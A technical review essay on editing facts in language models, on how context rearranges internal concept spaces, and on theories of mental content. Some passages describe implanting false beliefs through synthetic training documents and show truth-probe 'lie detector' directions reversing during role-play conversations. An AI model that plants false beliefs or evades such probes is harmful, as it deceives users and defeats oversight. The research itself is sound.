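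Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy, by about 22 points on average. Differences in distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop.

The evidence from real language models supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers made 36 edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", moving each answer one, two or three months earlier. The larger the move, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. Mamba's ring of months broke up in the same way. The loss on general reasoning is more informative than the damage to the ring, since some damage is unsurprising when the edits repeatedly contradict the model's month arithmetic.

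They also edited the countries of 25 European cities in GPT-2 XL. Moving Paris to Spain or the United Kingdom pulled all the cities and countries inwards in the model's space. The United Kingdom was further away than Spain in that space, and moving Paris there distorted the distances more. Over all 25 cities, an edit to the furthest country caused on average 15 per cent more distortion than an edit to the nearest, a small effect compared with the jump in the invented rings.

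### Many edits in a row

The damage builds up when an engineer makes many edits one after another. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, explain this by the uneven shape of activation space. Activations vary enormously along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest spread is about 128 million times the smallest one that isn't zero. They measure the effect of an edit along a direction by

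relative change = |c| / s

where c is how far the edit moves the activation along that direction, and s is the typical size of activations along it. A movement of 0.01 is a change of 1 per cent where s is 1, but ten times the usual signal where s is 0.001. If a hundred edits all push the same way, the movement is a hundred times as large.

A large relative change does no harm if later layers ignore that direction, and Ren and colleagues say that their theorem concerns fragility, not importance. They therefore checked whether the measure tracks performance over successive edits. Its rank correlation with success on the edited facts was −0.96 with MEMIT and −0.86 with ROME. However, both quantities change steadily as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

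They also ran stricter tests than most earlier work, requiring the model to write out its answer in full. On a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a single ROME edit produced the new answer in 36 per cent of cases, and the score on unrelated questions fell from an already low 15.5 to 3.0. After a long sequence of edits, the model gave 1 per cent of the new answers and got every unrelated question wrong. After 100 edits, its accuracy in mathematics was also close to zero. SCR, a method that keeps new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, produced 90 per cent of the new answers and left the score on unrelated questions at 15.5.

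Reasoning models had a further problem because an edit changed one answer but left intact the knowledge that supported the old one. The edit could make the right next word most probable, but the model would then return to the old fact in its written reasoning or make up an explanation that fitted the new one.

### Is the method to blame?

These failures may occur because facts share a space, so that changing one must change others. Alternatively, facts may be separable, and crude editing methods may cause the damage. The best support for the second explanation comes from *AlphaEdit* (2024), whose null-space editing method removes any part of an edit that would affect the keys of facts it is meant to preserve.

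In two dimensions, suppose Lyon's key is (1, 0) and Paris's key is k = (0.5, 0.87), so that their cosine is 0.5. Removing the part of k that lies along Lyon's key leaves p = (0, 0.87). The edit then becomes

W′x = Wx + (v − Wk)(p · x) / (p · k)

The fraction is 1 for Paris, so the layer returns exactly the new value. It is 0 for Lyon, so the edit no longer changes the output there, even though the keys overlap as much as before. Side effects can therefore be avoided when keys overlap, provided the keys differ in some direction.

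The protection covers only the keys it takes into account. Suppose a third subject has the key (0, 1). The plain edit would move its output by 0.87 times the change for Paris, but the protected edit moves it by 1.15 times that change. Protecting many facts may also leave little room for an edit.

AlphaEdit prevents much of the damage that editing does to a model's general abilities, but it rarely corrects the answers that depend on an edited fact. In tests by Ren and colleagues, it preserved nearly all of the reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics after 100 edits, while ROME destroyed it. After a long sequence of edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B produced 69 per cent of the new answers, but only 9 per cent of the answers that depended on the new facts were right.

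AlphaEdit also distorted the invented rings in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* less than ROME did. But when the new answer was two steps away from the original one, accuracy in the uninvolved ring fell by 48 points, compared with 67 for ROME. At four steps, even the ring whose facts AlphaEdit was supposed to preserve lost 54 points. This suggests that crude editing methods aren't the only cause of the damage, although a two-layer model fitting 2,048 entities may lack the spare directions that null-space editing needs.

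Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, treat an edit as moving one small region of a manifold while holding the rest still. They argue that methods like AlphaEdit leave too little room by forbidding any change in directions where keys vary a lot. Their own method allows such changes at a price. For a change Δ to the weight matrix, it minimises

error on the new facts + μ(s₁|Δu₁|² + s₂|Δu₂|² + …)

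Each u is a direction in which keys vary, s is the amount of variation along it, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The update also avoids the keys of all earlier edits. When a new fact takes a whole passage to state, the method anchors the edit at tokens with a high value of kᵀC⁻¹k. This quantity, which is also the denominator in ROME's formula, measures how unusual a key is, and an edit at a more unusual key disturbs everything else less.

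After 500 such edits in sequence, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of a sentence went from 93.8 to 94.2 per cent, and at judging grammar from 83.6 to 82.5 per cent. With two rival methods, accuracy fell close to zero within 100 edits, and with a third it did so by 500.

This is good evidence that collapse is avoidable. It is weaker evidence for a space of concepts than the word "manifold" suggests, because the method describes the space by the spread of keys in each direction, which can't distinguish a ring from a filled disc. The method aims to move one region and nothing else, which is also the aim of someone editing a catalogue. And a model that judges sentiment well can still be wrong about related facts, such as where Lyon is.

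Deciding between the two readings requires a fact that implies nothing about neighbouring facts. Suppose researchers use several methods to make a model believe that the capital of Peru is Cusco, and adjust the strength of each until the belief is equally firm with all of them. Without this adjustment, a weak edit could look harmless. *GeoEdit* (Feng, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Llama 2 7B, ROME preserved 93 per cent of unrelated answers, but the model did no better on the edited questions than it had before editing.

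The researchers would then measure how much the probability of the right capital drops for Ecuador, for other countries in the region and for Japan. If it always drops most for Ecuador and least for Japan, even with methods that leave the model's general abilities intact, the countries share a space. If these drops shrink towards zero as the methods improve, while the model still infers from the edit that foreign embassies in Peru are in Cusco, the facts are separable and the earlier methods were too crude. If the model keeps the right capital for Ecuador but fails to make the inference about embassies, that would suggest that the same structure carries both the wanted and the unwanted changes.

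### Training on documents instead

So far the best way to get a model to apply the consequences of an edited fact is to train it further on ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took a false claim for granted, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with system prompts that asserted the claim, using 24 false claims of varying plausibility.

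Their tests of how far a belief spreads never mentioned the claim. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents and models with a prompt both generally applied the false claims in all three kinds of task, though the most blatant falsehoods spread less well. A false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim but rarely changed answers to indirectly related questions.

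The model may have learned some of the related beliefs directly from the documents, because each set was based on a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim was true, including some of the claim's implications. But AlphaEdit still did badly when given the same description, split into single sentences. Training on paraphrases of the description also worked less well than training on varied documents, so variety seems to help the belief spread.

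Document training can also spread a belief too far. When training left out the web pages and the special tag at the start of each document, the model brought up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions. The main tests cover the consequences of a claim, so they don't show whether a model that is wrong about cakes is also slightly wrong about bread.

Beliefs trained into a model through documents were also hard to dislodge. When Slocum and colleagues told models to answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns, models trained on documents mostly kept the claim, while models that had only a prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to a reasoning model trained on documents, whereas the edited reasoning models that Ren and colleagues tested tended to return to the old fact as they reasoned. *Can you make models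 believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a model on documents with the claim in its prompt. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the belief was easier to argue away than one from ordinary document training.

How well an implanted claim took hold depended on the model's existing knowledge. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. An implanted inverse-cube law of gravity was much less robust. The model used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

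In a simple lookup table, every fact should be equally easy to replace with a false one. In a space of concepts, everything the model knows about orbits and planets would help make the law of gravity harder to change than a golfer's decision about which tour to join, which is connected to few other facts. But the training text must also have stated the law of gravity far more often than the golfer's decision, so the law would also be harder to change in a table that held many copies of it.

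## How context rearranges concepts

A prompt leaves a model's weights as they are, yet it can change how the model treats a concept for the rest of the text. If a prompt announces a new calendar in which Wednesday comes right after Monday, a capable model will go along with it. What happens to the ring of weekdays inside the model is less clear, and there are three ways to read it:

- **A stored space is bent.** The ring is still there and the prompt pushes its points about. Days that were neighbours should tend to move together, and some of the old order should survive.
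- **A new space is built.** The model works out an arrangement from the prompt, so it should do as well with words that had no order to begin with.
- **The model selects a role.** Training text contains many kinds of speaker, and the prompt indicates which one to continue. The activations should change on matters where that speaker would answer differently, and change back when another speaker takes over.

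Only the first is deformation in the sense defined at the start.

### Words on an invented grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. (This is not the Park who proposed the causal inner product.) A program then moved from square to neighbouring square and recorded each word it landed on. The prompt contained only this list, and Llama-3.1-8B had to continue it with a word next to the last one on the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead.

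The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent part of the prompt and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages varied most. With a long enough prompt, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid. One of the invented rings put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but opposite each other by layer 26, as in the ring.

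To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², summed over pairs of words that are linked on the graph

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The energy is low when linked words lie close together. (It would also be zero if all the words had collapsed to one point, but the plots and a standardised version of the measure rule that out.) As the prompt grew, the energy fell to its minimum, and shortly afterwards the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. Larger grids needed longer prompts before this happened.

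Park and colleagues also proved that if activations minimise this energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are the two smoothest non-constant patterns on the graph. For a ring, these are the slow waves described earlier, which arrange the weekdays in a circle. The measured components had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the predicted patterns for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice.

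A model could also do the task by copying, since any word that has appeared before probably has a neighbour beside it in the prompt. On a graph of n words, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in a prompt of l words is roughly 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, which is 87 per cent for a graph of 50 words and a prompt of 100. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, which does not match this curve or the corresponding curve for words that have appeared twice. This rules out copying that works perfectly after one or two appearances, though the model could still be copying in a way that becomes reliable more gradually.

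A preliminary intervention suggests that the arrangement has some influence on the output. The researchers moved a word's activation to another word's position along the first two components and left the other components unchanged. On the ring, the model's next word was then a neighbour of the second word in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent without the change. Using three components raised this to 77 per cent.

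These results favour the second reading, because ordinary English doesn't place "apple" and "bird" on a grid that the prompt could bend. The results for weekdays were more complicated. When Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a new order around a ring, the first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model continued the list as if the ordinary week applied only at first. It then stopped doing so, and with more examples it named each day's neighbours in the new order.

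So the old ring and the new one coexisted in different dimensions. It is hard to tell from this whether the model built the second ring or strengthened something it already had. The curve derived earlier from word statistics contains faster waves as well as the slow one. The wave that goes round twice a week spaces the days evenly in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday, and the wave that goes round three times spaces them in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. A prompt that introduced either order would only have to strengthen one wave. All other new orders need a mixture of waves, but for any arrangement of seven points there is a mixture that produces it.

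### Stating a new order outright

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave the new order as a rule instead of leaving the model to infer it. They told the model that the calendar had been redefined, listed the seven days in a random order, and added that the last day led back to the first. They then asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?"

They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers. For each day, they averaged the activations over many questions and subtracted the average for all the days. They then used RSA to compare the distances between the resulting vectors with the number of steps between the days, counted first around the new ring and then around the ordinary week. The table gives the average correlations over ten random orders.

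| Model | New order: days | New order: months | Old order: days | Old order: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

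In Gemma-31B, the shuffled order had almost completely replaced the ordinary one at this position, whereas a ring that had only been bent would have kept some of its ordinary order. The arrangement also depended on the calendar in the prompt, not just on how the researchers labelled the points. When the prompt contained the ordinary week, the arrangement had a correlation of 0.87 with the ordinary order and −0.10 with the shuffled one. The shuffled order still dominated when the rest of the prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story.

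Some smaller models did not adopt the new order. Qwen-9B kept the ordinary order of the week, and Llama-3.1-8B barely formed a new ring (a correlation of 0.08). Size is only part of the explanation, because the smallest Gemma model followed the new order of the days fairly well, and Qwen-9B did the same with the months of the year.

The researchers then described the same seven days as a family tree, with one day at the top, two below it and four below those. The ring disappeared, and days on the same level now lay close together. Distances between days correlated with differences in level at 0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B. David and Fomin correctly point out that relabelling a stored ring could never turn it into a tree, but a more drastic change to the stored points could, since a single matrix can map seven linearly independent vectors to any seven others.

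"Tree" also overstates the result. The main measure records only each item's level, so three bands in a row, with no branches, would score well. In larger trees made of everyday nouns, the model placed parents and children further apart than any other pairs, although they are direct neighbours in a tree. There was weaker evidence of branches, as bottom-level items lay closer together if they shared a recent ancestor. David and Fomin do not claim that the model reproduces the whole tree.

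Unrelated nouns are better evidence than weekdays that a model can build a new arrangement. Given a list of them and a statement that the last led back to the first, Gemma-31B arranged them in a closed ring, where the gap between the last word and the first was 1.06 times the usual distance between neighbours. Without that statement, the ring stayed open and the gap was 2.7 times the usual distance. For weekdays, David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds a new ring or reworks the old one, because their measurements cannot distinguish the two.

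### Why the two weekday results differ

In one study the ordinary week dominated the activations, and in the other it vanished. David and Fomin suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a stated rule makes it explicit that the ordinary week no longer applies, whereas the model has to infer this from a list of examples. Second, Park and colleagues averaged activations at the weekday words, while David and Fomin measured them at the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the whole question.

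David and Fomin's results directly support the second reason. They followed Gemma-31B's activations through the question and found that the weekday token still reflected the ordinary order. The new order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence. The studies therefore agree about the weekday token.

The choice of measure and model probably matters too. The first two principal components show only the largest differences between points, so a new ring could be present but too small to appear there, whereas RSA in the full space uses every dimension. The main model in the earlier study was Llama-3.1-8B, which also failed to form a usable ring when David and Fomin stated the order outright. Giving Gemma-31B the list of examples and reading both positions would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this yet.

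In both studies, the model still represented the usual order of the week somewhere while it answered using a different order. Neither result looks like smooth bending, in which the new ring would gradually replace the old one in the same place.

### What the patching test shows

David and Fomin tested whether the model uses its new arrangement by patching the day in the question. If the prompt asked what follows Monday, they replaced the activation at "Monday" with the activation at, say, "Friday" from the same context. Gemma-31B then always named the day that follows Friday in the prompt's calendar, whether new or ordinary. Patching in a random vector of the same size changed the answer only at the rate expected by chance.

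They conclude that the model computes the answer through a map built from the context rather than looking it up. The experiment excludes a fixed table in the weights, which would have given the same successor under both calendars. But the prompt lists which day follows which. A model could pass this test without using a ring by carrying the name "Friday" forward, finding it in the list and reading off the next entry.

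This is more likely because the researchers patched the token for the day, where they had found the *old* order, rather than the end of the prompt, where they had found the new one. They acknowledge that the test shows which token matters and how deep in the network, but not which geometric direction carries the information. A stronger test would move the activation at the end of the prompt one step round the new ring, change nothing else, and check whether the answer moves on by one day.

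The models' mistakes are also more like what we would expect from reading a list than from moving round a ring. Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B always got the next day in the new order right, but averaged only 57 and 44 per cent when asked to jump between one and six steps without showing any working. They had little trouble with the same jumps in the ordinary week, and almost none in the new order when the prompt told them to go one step at a time.

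### Answers that change sides during a conversation

So far the context has changed the order of some words. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied something more general, the direction that separates true answers from false ones. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied each question with the answer "Yes" and again with "No", recorded the activation at the answer word, and fitted a logistic regression to these activations to tell true answers from false ones.

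For a set of questions, they defined a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

where φ is the regression's score for an answer to question q. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1 (invented numbers), the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores change places, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means that the regression now takes false answers for true ones.

When Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it just two examples of wrong answers, the margin on ordinary science questions became negative. But the regression might have found a direction for the answer the model is supposed to give, which is usually the true one, rather than a direction for truth. To separate these possibilities, they added opposite-day prompts to the regression's training data and still labelled answers by whether they were factually true, so the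 new direction had to pick out true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

This direction also failed during longer conversations. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin had become negative for questions about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). Generic questions, mostly about science, kept a positive margin, partly because the researchers chose a layer where the regression still classified them well. But generic questions held up better than the others at every layer they checked.

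The answers to some questions therefore crossed from one side of the direction to the other. The direction itself didn't simply reverse, since that would have affected every question. The model's written answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras and from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent on questions about consciousness, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

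Lampinen and colleagues favour the third reading, that the model is playing a role. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as each side spoke. Conversations written by other models had about the same effect as one Gemma had taken part in. A single exchange at the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier answers, moved the margin much of the way back, but it did not rise above zero.

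The margin moved much less after a science-fiction story in which a language model that shares Gemma's name becomes conscious than after the conversation about consciousness. If the subject alone rearranged the activations, the story should have had a similar effect. Whether the model appeared to have made the claims itself mattered more. However, there were only a few conversations and two stories, and they differed in more than who was speaking.

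The role reading explains the grid of words poorly. No familiar kind of speaker puts "apple" next to "bird", so the model has to learn each position from the list. Different readings may be right for different experiments, because a question about which day comes next may not involve the same changes as a question about whether the speaker is a god.

Steering became less predictable too. At the token just before the answer, the researchers fitted a second direction that predicts whether the right answer is "Yes". Without a conversation, pushing the activation along it made the model more likely to say "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "No". For consciousness, the push worked the same way before and after. Hewitt had found that a vector's effect can change with its strength, and here it changed with the preceding text.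 Anyone who uses such a direction as a lie detector would have to check it in the kind of conversation where it will be used, and even then the result may not carry over to another subject. (Whether the direction still represents truth after a reversal is a separate question.)

### How far each word moves

Redefining the week and claiming to be a god are unusual things to find in a prompt. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested much milder contexts on 23 models from six families. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five others that drew attention to one side of the concept, such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The displacement of a word is

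φ(w) = h(w in the new sentence) − h(w in the neutral sentence)

If context moved every word the same distance in the same direction, the distances between words would not change. Context therefore rearranges concepts only to the extent that it moves them differently.

Hu and colleagues found that the displacements did differ from word to word. The first principal component accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of their variation. But principal components normally describe variation around the average, and the average displacement was substantial. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was about 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. Context therefore produced a shift that was in good part common to all the words, along with a change specific to each.

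The individual part was correlated with properties of the word. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models for which the paper lists figures. The displacements of concrete words, such as names of objects, also tended to stay closer to the average direction than those of abstract words (−0.21 to −0.41). The correlations were modest but had the same sign in all four models and at every depth tested.

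The pattern also carried over from one model to another. To predict how a word w moves in model B, Hu and colleagues looked in model A for words that move in a similar way, then averaged those words' displacements in B:

predicted φ_B(w) = Σ s_A(w, u) φ_B(u) / Σ |s_A(w, u)|

Here u runs over the 80 per cent of words used for training, and s_A is the cosine similarity between the displacements of w and u in A. With Qwen2.5-7B as model A, the formula predicted how far new words moved in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models and how their movement differed from the average. The predictions were far from exact, but shuffling the weights s_A removed nearly all of their predictive power.

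If separately trained models rearrange words in similar ways, the rearrangement probably reflects something about the words or about the text on which all the models trained. Of the experiments so far, this one best fits the idea that context bends a stored space. It isn't a direct test, because the prediction relies on words that move alike, whereas deformation requires nearby words to move alike. Researchers could test this with Hu and colleagues' data by comparing the similarity of two words' displacements with the distance between the words in the neutral sentence.

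### Following a story and a series of numbers

Context can also change a model's position in a space without changing the space itself. A story may seem more or less sad to a reader as it goes on, while the relation between sadness and anger stays the same. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes a story as a path through such a fixed space. It combines Gärdenfors's idea that interpretations lie at definite distances from each other with the idea that each new sentence makes some of them more probable and others less so.

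In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated each emotion after every sentence of a story, as in the six-emotion experiment described earlier. The researchers also recorded the activation at the end of each sentence in runs where the model was not asked about emotions. Linear probes on those activations predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The emotions were also arranged similarly in the activations and the ratings. The distances between them had a correlation of 0.92, though six emotions provide only 15 distances.

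Bigelow and colleagues then steered the model towards one emotion at a time. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distance between two emotions predicted the size of the side effect, with a correlation of 0.65. For genres, the correlation was 0.42. Steering moved the model's reading of the story, so this is not a test for deformation, though it resembles one. If sadness and anger lie close together, moving the reading towards one also moves it towards the other, even if the emotions themselves stay in place. The result supports the concept-space account but does not show that context deforms the space.

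In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a simpler kind of text, where they knew exactly what the model should infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. Its activations lay along one curve for different averages and along another for different spreads.

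The researchers gave the model 1,000 numbers with an average of 300, then switched to an average of 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. The model's average moved quickly to the new value, but its spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations went through a region where the model was much less certain, rather than moving along the curve from 300 to 700 at a constant spread.

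Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose the model based its prediction on a window of recent numbers, nine tenths of them from the new source. Their average would be 660, most of the way to 700, but their standard deviation would be

√(100² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 400²) ≈ 156

so the spread would still be more than half as large again as it should be. The detour is a sensible response to conflicting evidence. It also means that a path can be natural for the model without following the curve of equally certain states, which is a complication for using such curves as a standard for steering.

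### Structure that the model has but cannot use

The model seemed to form a small map of the grid of words as it read. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a map. They repeated the experiment with grids and lines of 16 or 25 words in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, and found that the activations generally came to reflect the grid or line.

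They then changed only how they asked for the next word. In one version, the list began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the list was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in a new reply. The models did well in the first version and badly in the second, even with a longer list. The graph was just as clear in the activations in the second version, if anything slightly clearer.

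In a second task, the models had to apply a rule. After the list, they were given up to ten examples, each pairing a word with, say, the word two squares below it, and then had to complete a new pair. Accuracy was low nearly everywhere, and the best results, on the four-by-four grid, were about 40 per cent. For rules that moved only one square, even that was little better than the 33 per cent expected from naming a random neighbour from the list.

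When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word outright, some of the models scored above 75 per cent on the small grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The words' activations reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the list, so the map did not seem to carry over to the part of the prompt where the models had to use it. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert", meaning that a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it for the task.

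Models that reason in writing before they answer did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini could often apply the rules to words arranged in a line, but failed on grids. The two Gemini models made essentially no mistakes when the prompt stated the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, so current models may well manage the grids. If they do so by writing out the coordinates first, they will be using a description in the text instead of the map in their activations.

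This also bears on the redefined week. David and Fomin found that large models use a new order, while Lepori and colleagues found that models mostly can't use a new grid. The results may differ because David and Fomin stated the structure in the prompt, while Lepori and colleagues left the model to infer it. In both studies, models did well when they could read the relations in the prompt. The new ring of weekdays could therefore result from reading the list, and the models could be answering from the list itself.

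A map could arise in the activations without being of much use. In the list of words, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours on the grid. Suppose attention adds a little of the preceding word's vector to each word's own. On a ring of ten words whose vectors start at right angles to one another, let each word's average activation become its own vector plus half of each neighbour's. Neighbouring words then have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17, and all others 0. A plot of these activations could show a ring even though the model has only mixed adjacent words. This mixing would also explain why Park and colleagues could change the next word by moving an activation, since the traces of its neighbours would move with it. It would also explain why the ring would be little help with a rule about words several steps away.

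## What makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another

When a language model reads "Monday", its activation at that word lands near one of seven points arranged in a ring. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, and calling this point "the model's Monday" blurs the two. The vehicle is the activation, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers add to and multiply. The content is what the activation is about, presumably a day of the week. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both a direction in activation space and a property of the input, such as positive sentiment.

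Experiments on a model's activations study vehicles, the internal states that may represent something. They show where the points lie in activation space and what happens when a researcher moves one. But a ring of points counts as knowledge of the week only if something makes the ring represent the week.

### Fourteen ways to read a ring

Suppose seven points are evenly spaced on a circle, and we know only the distances between them. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to pair the points with the days of the week. If the days must keep their usual order around the circle, we can put Monday at any of the seven points and Tuesday at either of its neighbours, and the positions of the other days follow. That leaves 7 × 2 = 14 pairings, which are the seven rotations of the circle and their mirror images. We can't use the distances to choose among these 14, or to establish that the points represent days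 at all. The note names A to G also form a cycle of seven, since A comes after G, and they fit the circle equally well.

A real ring is less regular. If Saturday and Sunday were slightly closer together than other neighbouring days, only two of the 14 pairings would still fit: the correct one, and the mirror image that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday and Thursday with Tuesday. A few more irregularities would rule out the mirror image too. But such irregularities help only if we already know that the points stand for days.

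The mathematician Max Newman stated the general worry in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, and Newman replied that any collection with the right number of members has any structure we like. For example, we can pair each of seven chairs with a different point on the ring and call two chairs "linked" if their points are neighbours, so that the chairs form a ring too. If we may choose the relation freely, then we learn only that there are seven chairs when we are told that they have the structure of the ring.

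Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes this reading of Newman from a milder one, on which we know how the things are related but not which things they are. The milder reading fits the weekdays because we specify both relations (distance in the model and order in the calendar) in advance. A match between them is a real discovery, but it still leaves 14 possible pairings of internal states with days.

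Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows that more facts don't solve the problem if we look only inside the system. The model also connects Monday with going back to work and Saturday with football, and no rotation of the ring preserves those connections, but we can reinterpret the predicates along with the names. Let "Monday" stand for Tuesday, "Tuesday" for Wednesday, and so on, and let "weekend" cover Sunday and Monday. "Saturday is part of the weekend" is still true, because "Saturday" now stands for Sunday. In general, take any shuffle π of all the objects there are. If a name stood for a, let it stand for π(a), and if a predicate was true of x, let it be true of π(x). Every sentence then keeps its truth value, however many sentences there are.

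Separately trained models often arrange their activations in similar ways, and some researchers infer that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that matching geometry does not determine what either model represents. If two models arrange some of their activations in identical rings, both rings could represent the days of the week, or one could represent the days and the other musical notes.

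In practice, researchers identify which point in a model's activation space represents Monday by giving the model the word "Monday" and recording the resulting activation. They are therefore relying on a theory of content, namely that what a state represents depends on what causes it.

### What causes the state

According to causal and informational theories, a state represents what it reliably occurs with, as smoke occurs with fire. In Fred Dretske's 1981 version, a state carries the information that something is true only if that thing is certain to be true given the state and suitable background conditions. Only one of the 14 pairings matches each point with the word that produces it, so the theory easily rules out the rotations. It also explains why a probe's success matters. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on such a theory nothing special prevents a language model from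 representing the world.

If a state represents whatever produces it, it can't misrepresent anything. Suppose the model is given "the day before Tuesday" and ends up at the point for Wednesday. We want to say that it has mistaken Monday for Wednesday. But on this view the point represents "Wednesday, or the day before Tuesday when the model errs", so the model has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Dretske's strict definition doesn't allow for error either, since a state can't carry the information that something is so when it isn't.

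The causal theory also seems to imply that the ring represents the words for the days rather than the days themselves. People can type "Monday" on any day of the week, so actual Mondays do little to put a model in its "Monday" state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports a similar point from Ruth Millikan, that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow.

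### What the state is for

Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This allows for error, because a thing can fail to perform its function, as a stuck fuel gauge does. His proposal belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that tie content to functions and usually derive those functions from a history of selection. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence. In a language model, training plays the role that natural selection plays for hearts.

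The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Millikan thinks the meaning of the signal in the frog's visual system depends on what the rest of the frog needs from it. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so she concludes that the signal means "food". Karen Neander thinks the meaning depends on what the visual system evolved to respond to. The visual system can't detect nutritional value, so she concludes that the signal means "something small, dark and moving".

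Neander intends her theory only for perception, but a similar approach to the ring would again yield the word, because words are all that the early layers can detect. Millikan's approach looks at the later layers. When a text asked for the day after Monday, they produced "Tuesday" from this point on the ring, and training strengthened the weights responsible because "Tuesday" was right. If the point stood for Wednesday, training would have been rewarding a wrong answer all along. This excludes the other 13 pairings. (It assumes that the output "Tuesday" means Tuesday, but the people who wrote the training text had already settled that.)

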